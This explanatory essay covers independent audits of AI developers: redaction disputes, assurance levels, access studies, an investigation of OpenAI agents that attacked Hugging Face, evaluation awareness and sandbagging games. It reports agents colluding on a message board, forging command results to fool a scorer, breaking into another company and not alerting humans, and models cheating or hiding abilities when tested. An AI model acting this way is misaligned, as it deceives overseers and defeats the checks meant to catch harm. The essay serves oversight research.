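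OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by the findings. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This suggests that refusing developers' money doesn't by itself make an evaluator fully independent.

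### The critics of OpenAI's November programme

Much of the criticism of the November agreements concerns access to OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says its assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

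This rule probably does the most harm when an employee has bad news, such as a broken monitor, and may not want the company to hear that they are talking to Apollo. The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a decent protection, because readers can infer something from a refusal, but it only helps with information that someone has dared to tell Apollo.

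That autumn OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the real reason for the firings, other employees could easily conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

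Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the outside teams. It argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what is investigated. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

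OpenAI's influence over scope varies. It acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Apollo Research, by contrast, probably had a large say in choosing the four claims about scheming that it is assigned to test. Eight days before the announcement, it published an article on four claims that every safety case about scheming must make. But the article also called for persistent access, and Apollo has only four months.

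Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. It will also publish some of what it learns. This work may be useful, but a Goodfire report that finds no problems should carry less weight as an independent check.

### Should the developer be able to edit?

Developers have legitimate reasons to see a draft. A report that describes an unrepaired security hole would help attackers, and a working jailbreak for biology could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators also learn how a company trains its models, which a competitor would pay a lot to know. Reuters's sources said both companies fear that embedded staff could take such knowledge to a rival. One proposed remedy was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because so few specialists are available, this would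 leave some developers without good evaluators, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside.

Developers can also correct auditors' mistakes. METR and Redwood had so many records in the Hugging Face investigation that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI's engineers knew the systems, so they were well placed to notice errors.

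The AI Evaluator Forum accepts most of this, since its letter allows redactions for such reasons. The main disagreement is over who decides whether a particular sentence qualifies. The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters. A monitor's blind spots, for example, interest both attackers and customers who rely on the monitor. A company that hopes to go public also has a strong financial reason to treat embarrassing passages as secret.

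Hidden redactions lower an audit's effective detection rate. In an invented example, a team finds 80% of serious failures, and the developer removes half of those findings without disclosing it. The published reports then reveal only 40% of the failures. A reader who put the chance of a serious gap at 30% should lower it to about 8% after a clean report from the team itself, but only to about 20% after a clean report that the developer has edited. The reader also can't tell which kind of report it is. If the report discloses that the developer removed a finding about the biology classifier, readers will at least know that the audit found a problem.

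The developer's comments and its deletions therefore need different rules. The developer could comment in writing on anything, and the evaluator would decide what to change. For a deletion, the developer would have to give a category and a date when the redaction ends. The evaluator can usually describe a security hole once someone has fixed it, so a delay would protect customers just as well as a permanent deletion. Trade secrets may need longer, but the evaluator could still publish the conclusion and say that part of the evidence is missing.

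### Four remedies compared

Disclosing redactions is the easiest remedy to adopt because it requires no new institution or money, and Apollo's terms already provide for it. It doesn't help with failures that the evaluator had no permission to look for or chose to understate.

Pooled funding would break the direct link between a developer's payment and its auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company. Anthropic's commitment to Accenture's programme averages $200 million a year, so developers could evidently afford to contribute more.

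Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than whether the money is pooled. If developers paid into a fund but each picked its own evaluator, the evaluator would have nearly as much reason to please the developer as if the developer paid it directly. A fund with a few large contributors would also have to stop any of them from leaving after a bad report. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the money for their study themselves. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money, with an independent non-profit in charge. That could work if the forum doesn't choose the non-profit's board.

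Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, but it requires enough qualified auditors for a lottery. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Several private firms already attack misuse safeguards, so a lottery among them is realistic. For deception in advanced models, there may be only two or three suitable teams, and a lottery could assign a biology group instead of Apollo. An outside body could choose the best team instead, provided that the developer couldn't dismiss it. The developer might be allowed to reject a few individuals on security grounds, with the number of rejections published.

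An overseer of auditors would address careless or timid work, which the other remedies mostly don't. A 2002 US law created one for finance after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. The overseer, a non-profit corporation, decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. However, Duflo and colleagues point out that companies still chose and paid their auditors.

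An overseer for AI could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It could also read the unredacted reports and decide whether a disputed passage is a trade secret, which neither the developer nor the evaluator can judge impartially. It would need some of the same scarce specialists as the auditors, though ruling on redactions should take far fewer of them than repeating an audit. Repeating tests can confirm whether a classifier blocks 95% of a list, but it can't verify a judgement that the overall risk is low. To check that judgement, the overseer would have to read the reasoning and perhaps ask another group to reach its own conclusion from the same evidence.

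## How much access and time does an auditor need?

Even if the developer can't dismiss an auditor or edit their report, the auditor will miss failures they lack the access or time to find. The developer usually decides which systems an outside auditor can use, which records they can read and how long they have. More access and time should help, but they also cost money and put secrets at risk, so it matters which additional failures they would reveal.

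### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor trusts the company. They range from AAL-1, where the auditor takes the company's word for most things, to AAL-4, where the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Typical methods | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
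| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | A partial view of the model's internals (grey-box access); samples of logs; safety cases; records of past incidents | Repeating some of the developer's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one customers use | $1 million or more |
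| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The full internals of every model; any system, record or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and the physical facilities | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

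In the earlier biology classifier example, a configuration mistake left an older product without the classifier. An AAL-1 auditor would probably notice if the classifier failed on standard test questions. They would probably not learn about the older product, because the audit covers one system and can't detect gaps between the documents and what the company does.

An AAL-2 auditor compares policy with practice and could find the older product if it fell within the sample. They could also catch a developer that had published only its best test results. But they assume the sample is representative and that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor can look anywhere and would catch most attempts to hide a product. An AAL-4 auditor should detect even forged records, but could still miss a method of evasion nobody has anticipated.

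Brundage and colleagues based these levels on practice in other fields, including financial auditing, nuclear power and arms control. They don't report any test in which AAL-2 auditors found more than AAL-1 auditors, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits. The scale is useful for describing what an auditor did, but it doesn't measure what share of failures the auditor would find.

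Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, alongside measures such as destroying sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so a company could meet that goal without an unannounced inspection.

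This seems to merge chip verification with unscheduled checks of a classifier's live settings, which don't need to go together. Verifying chips may well require new technology, but an AAL-2 auditor could check the settings without it, as soon as the developer agreed.

### When a sound finding misleads

A longer audit is not necessarily a broader one. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about a whole company that rests on a sound finding about one part of it. They describe four kinds:

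- Portfolio blindness comes from auditing the most visible system. OpenAI's public products ran with classifiers in June 2026, while the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion did not. An auditor of the products could have written an accurate, reassuring report that month.
- Configuration drift makes a finding out of date. Suppose an auditor tests the biology classifier on Monday, and on Thursday an engineer raises the score at which it intervenes, because customers have complained about refusals. The auditor's result now describes a classifier that nobody is using.
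- Safe components can make an unsafe assembly. Each agent in OpenAI's hacking test had its own sandbox, and the internal software store had a legitimate purpose. Together they gave hundreds of agents a message board.
- A boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public service well and its research computers badly. Someone who steals the model can run it without the classifier. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading developers.

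They conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis. This is right for anyone who wants to know how dangerous a company is overall. But a narrow audit misleads only if someone reads it as a broad one, and a clear list of what the auditor didn't examine would prevent much of the damage. With perhaps a few hundred specialists available, a thorough test of one important safeguard may be more useful than a quick look at all of them.

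### What experiments show about access

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting something in a model and seeing which auditors find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send queries through an API, the interface customers' software uses, did not.

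That supports giving auditors more than a customer's access. However, the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. With so few teams, skill could also have made a difference. Goyal and colleagues cite other work in which lie detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors without that access.

In their own study, Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, called a probe. The probe receives what an auditor with a certain level of access would see, and learns from labelled examples to answer the auditor's question. Training a probe takes little computation, so they could repeat each audit with many combinations of model access, number of queries and computing power, measured by the probe's size. The lowest level of access was the model's output. Higher levels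 added the raw scores behind the output, then the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power, more than access |
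| Detect whether the developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access above all, especially to early layers |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first hidden layer the auditor could see; queries and computing power helped modestly |

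The number of queries matters for the first task because the auditor is estimating averages. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so going from 4 queries to 100 cuts it to a fifth. Detecting manipulation is different because a swapped answer can look plausible. Access to early layers probably helps because they still carry detailed traces of the input, which won't match the auditor's question if the answer was swapped.

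In the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues also tested the probe on kinds of lies it hadn't seen in training. More access didn't always help with these, but more computing power did. Testing on unfamiliar lies is more realistic, since an auditor can't collect examples of every lie a future model might tell.

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when more of one can make up for less of the other without making the audit worse. Auditors and developers can then negotiate how much of each the auditor gets. An auditor who wants to estimate an average could accept shallower access in return for more queries, but that would be a poor trade for an auditor who suspects that the developer is swapping the answers.

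The biology classifier involves both kinds of question. The share of listed requests that it blocks is an average, so thousands of extra queries might help more than examining its internals. Checking whether the developer gave the auditor the same classifier that customers get is closer to the manipulation task. These are only analogies, because none of the three tasks involved attacking a safeguard.

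The study is better evidence about which resources matter for which task than about how much of each a real auditor needs. The classifiers in the fairness task had five inputs and learned from synthetic data, and no probe had more than 200,000 parameters. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probes on more than a thousand models whose true answers they already knew, which a real auditor couldn't do. They treat their scores as lower bounds, since a better method might get more from the same resources. Unlike a probe, a real auditor can interview engineers and ask for more logs, and doing so made a large difference in the one real case the public can examine closely.

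### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

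By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

They also couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first account of the incident that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". It told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

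The investigators learned a lot about what happened from 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

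### What the extra days changed

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. They started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during that visit. They sent OpenAI a draft on 1 August, warning that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the material was.

On their second visit, the investigators found a way to check how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search. This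 time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent.

Other auditors could copy this method, which uses one set of records to test whether another is complete. It is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both sets and agents had gained control of the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied its contents. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much but couldn't rule it out.

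On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that at least 96 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent had made a command appear to return something other than its real result. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that it saw no altered logs, because a log can accurately record a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

Missing data alone probably doesn't explain why the investigators hadn't found the false entries earlier. The entries turned up in about 7% of transcripts, so if the 285 or so transcripts available on the second visit were typical, about 20 of them contained some. But on that visit the investigators searched for attempts to deceive humans, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. The investigators needed time to follow up an odd result and then ask a better question.

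They also needed a great deal of computing power. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and by the last visit OpenAI let them use the model up to ten times as fast as on the first. The agents used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, which looks too low if audits of large groups of agents usually require this much reading.

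Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem, because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that the agent had labelled the submission deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check, though it would have needed access to the same confidential transcripts.

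### What the investigators could not establish

The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for an audit of safeguards. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's systems, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. They also had no mandate to find out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

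Some of these questions would be hard to answer by reading alone. Learning what the agents might have done under different instructions would require running the model with those instructions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had neither kind of access to the main model in this case.

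OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. METR's version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions" apart from removals "explicitly noted in this report". The web version, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has essentially the same statement. A short summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted the next day lists what was out of scope but doesn't mention redactions.

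The statement means that the text marks any important removal, not that OpenAI removed nothing important. The marked removals include some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and METR doesn't say how much that context mattered. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI withheld details about how often the agents' software environments reset, which METR considered immaterial. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than an undisclosed edit, but they have to trust the investigators about what was in them.

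### Where it belongs on the assurance scale

The investigation fits AAL-1 best, though imperfectly. It covered one incident and took four weeks from agreement to publication. Even AAL-1 assumes that auditors can query the system under examination, and these investigators could not.

In other ways it went further than AAL-1. The investigators based their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and tested how complete that evidence was, while an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. Their findings about what the agents did that week deserve close to the confidence of an AAL-2 audit. The findings provide hardly any assurance about OpenAI's safeguards, because the investigators weren't allowed to assess them.

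OpenAI called the work an independent investigation of "model alignment issues", which describes its subject fairly. A customer who took it as a review of OpenAI's security would be making an abstraction error.

### Can developers give more access safely?

METR attributes most of the redactions it explains to OpenAI's wish to protect intellectual property, but developers have broader worries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, lists seven risks of giving outsiders access. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident or steal the outsider's credentials, and access might continue after the work ends.

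Google supported the project and staff from AI developers joined its workshops, so we might expect it to take developers' concerns seriously, though evaluators took part too. Some of the danger is clearly real. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year, including one in which attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but an evaluator that held several companies' unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

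The risk depends on the kind of access. A customer can already send a model queries and try to copy its abilities from the replies, so an auditor with an ordinary account adds almost no risk. Access to the weights is far more sensitive because someone who stole them could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate each risk separately for six types of access and recommend familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a set date. Under that approach, an auditor measuring the biology classifier's block rate wouldn't receive the weights because the work doesn't require them.

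For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from company mergers, where rivals sometimes have to examine each other's secrets before a deal. A "clean team" reads the material in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in business decisions where that material would be useful. Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops, with legal penalties for leaks. A company could also split the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

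On-site work seems practical, since in the OpenAI investigation the company let three outsiders analyse over a thousand unedited transcripts at its offices, mostly with the help of AI agents. But it also made the report less accurate, because METR added some examples after leaving the building and then couldn't confirm details, including whether one agent had gone through with a plan. In another case, the investigators had seen many similar pieces of evidence but hadn't collected them before they left. A supervised connection to the records until publication would have solved this without letting the material leave OpenAI's systems.

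On-site work also makes it easier for a company to see what the auditors are looking for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this, so that developers can't prepare for the next round. One candidate is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that could keep the auditor's tests secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor. Anthropic and AISI have tried a version of this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, auditors who want secrecy may have to request more records than they need, so that the company can't tell which ones matter.

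None of these methods fully solves the problem of the locked model. Encrypting it was sensible, because its agents had just broken into another company. OpenAI could load it onto an isolated machine and let outsiders run supervised experiments, but it wrongly believed the model was isolated in July. A stricter arrangement, with no network connection and constant supervision, would probably be safe enough for short tests of how the model responds to different instructions. If a developer refuses such a request without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

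## Can a test reveal failures when the model recognises it as a test?

An auditor who can run a model as often as they like can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen created a cruder version of this problem when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016.

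### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation hired the West Virginia University team that exposed the cars. The council wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run with low NOx emissions, according to the team's slides (CAFEE, 2019), and the researchers weren't looking for cheating. The award was small, about $69,000, according to another of the team's presentations (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

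Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesel cars. They drove each car with portable measuring equipment on board over five Californian routes, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars then went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory.

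Two of the three cars emitted about half the NOx limit or less in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car stayed at or below the limit on the road except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

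Innocent causes, such as steep hills, couldn't easily explain the extra pollution on the road. The third car's emissions stayed low on most of the same roads, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory cycle. The measurements couldn't show what caused the gap, however. Regulators demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to using a "defeat device". They had given the cars a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

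Thompson and colleagues found the gap by measuring the same cars under test conditions and in ordinary use, without seeing any of Volkswagen's software. An AI auditor could do something similar.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators had something specific to look for, and the EPA soon began screening other manufacturers' cars for it. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, in which case the developer may be as badly misled as the auditor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined two models at successive stages of training. Both already distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation, to some extent, before their developer had trained them to act as assistants. Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse, so the effect is also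 less predictable than Volkswagen's.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have three main ways to measure it, and each can miss cases that another would find.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning and count how often it mentions one. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

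Researchers can also ask the model directly whether it thinks it is being tested. The question may itself prompt the suspicion, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had considered the possibility beforehand. The model could also answer falsely.

The third method is to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. They recorded how the model's activity differed within each pair, then used the average difference to score new prompts. They tested six models whose weights anyone can download, and at the best-performing layer of each, the scores separated test questions from real conversations at above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

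That is better than chance but far from a reliable detector. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, so the scores may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues think their matched pairs make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model distinguishes tests from real use, which might not affect its behaviour.

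Prompts whose internal scores suggested a test were hardly more likely than others to make the models say they suspected one. The models stated too few suspicions for much of a comparison, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, describes a similar pattern. The model's internals suggested unstated awareness in 6.5% of turns, while the model stated awareness in only 1.1%.

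### How common is it?

Models' stated awareness of being tested can rise quickly during training. In a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, it reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

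The size of the problem depends heavily on what researchers count. Anthropic now has an AI investigator examine a model's internals during each test conversation, and a second model score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. The pseudonymous writer cheema reports the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). OpenAI's researchers instead counted statements in the reasoning of six models, and Infobae reports their results in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

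| Models | What counted as awareness | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Six downloadable models (Heidari and colleagues) | Any sign of suspicion in the text, during an honesty test | 0.2–6.1% of responses |
| Claude Mythos Preview (hugobowne) | Internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test | About 29% of test conversations |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (cheema) | Internal signs connected to a specific choice | 43% of test conversations |
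| Six OpenAI models (Infobae) | A statement in the model's reasoning | 57.0–83.7% of test cases |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests and definitions differ. Comparisons within one measure are more useful. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 compares with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, so awareness seems to be increasing in Anthropic's models.

Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The public lost an independent assessment as a result, but the decision was honest and probably more useful to readers than a favourable report with a warning in the appendix.

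### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition makes a difference, researchers have to compare how the model behaves when it is and isn't aware of being tested, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made the second comparison at OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They measured how often six models respected warnings they met during a task, in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of Volkswagen's result, and an auditor who relied on the test would have thought the models less safe than they were.

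The likely explanation is that the models misidentified the test's purpose. Some mistook it for a test of prompt injection, which checks whether a model ignores instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. A model that makes this mistake may ignore a genuine warning. According to Infobae, models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about warnings, compared with 22.8% when they mistook it for a prompt injection test.

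Those figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models succeeded substantially more often when told the correct purpose, and less often when told a wrong one. This is fairly strong evidence that a model's belief about the purpose matters more than its recognition of the test. The gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the real cases only roughly matched the test cases.

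An informal experiment on an Anthropic model found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one line in one environment. The result may also fit OpenAI's finding, because the line hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that the task is a test.

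According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Opus 4.6. The model then cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions and misuse, but its behaviour on other tests changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appears in tests. Or suspicion might be part of how the model recognises a misuse attempt, in which case suppressing it removes a protection that would also work in real life. Mowshowitz complains that it shouldn't be hard to test which is right.

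Anthropic reported that awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on the behaviour of a later model, Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic says how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers who see the 43% figure don't know which way to adjust the other results.

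Models may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The average effects were small, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones don't. Auditors should therefore avoid using accounts that identify them as evaluators.

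Evaluation awareness matters most for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request or staying inside a sandbox. The biology classifier from the opening example is probably less affected, because it is a separate program with a narrow job. A larger risk for the classifier is that the developer supplies a version for the test that customers don't get, as Volkswagen did.

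### Can auditors catch a model that hides its abilities?

A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, in a test of dangerous abilities. If a model that could help make a biological weapon appears unable to, its developer may decide that the model doesn't need strong safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would notice sandbagging.

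The study, led by AISI, was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how many were. To confuse the blue team, the red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

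In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read their answers and examine their internals. It judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models, caught one of the two that were sandbagging (hiding their abilities), and recommended the other as the only model fit to release.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It judged two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than tossing a coin. The methods differed a good deal in how useful they were:

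- Reading the models' answers failed against the sandbagger called Cedar. The red team had trained it to imitate a smaller, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. The blue team was meanwhile very suspicious of a model that really was weak. It was a copy of the small model that the team had been given as a trusted comparison, padded to look larger.
- Changing the prompt to bring out better performance was unreliable. Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to irrelevant text.
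- Probes that looked for deception in the models' internals correctly singled out Cedar, but the double negatives set off false alarms in other models. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.
- Training a model on a single correct answer from the test worked best. It brought out Cedar's hidden ability and would have exposed the other sandbagger, Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the relevant task. Some harmless models also improved, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging.

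Training an AI system not to refuse requests, by contrast, brought out nothing from either sandbagger.

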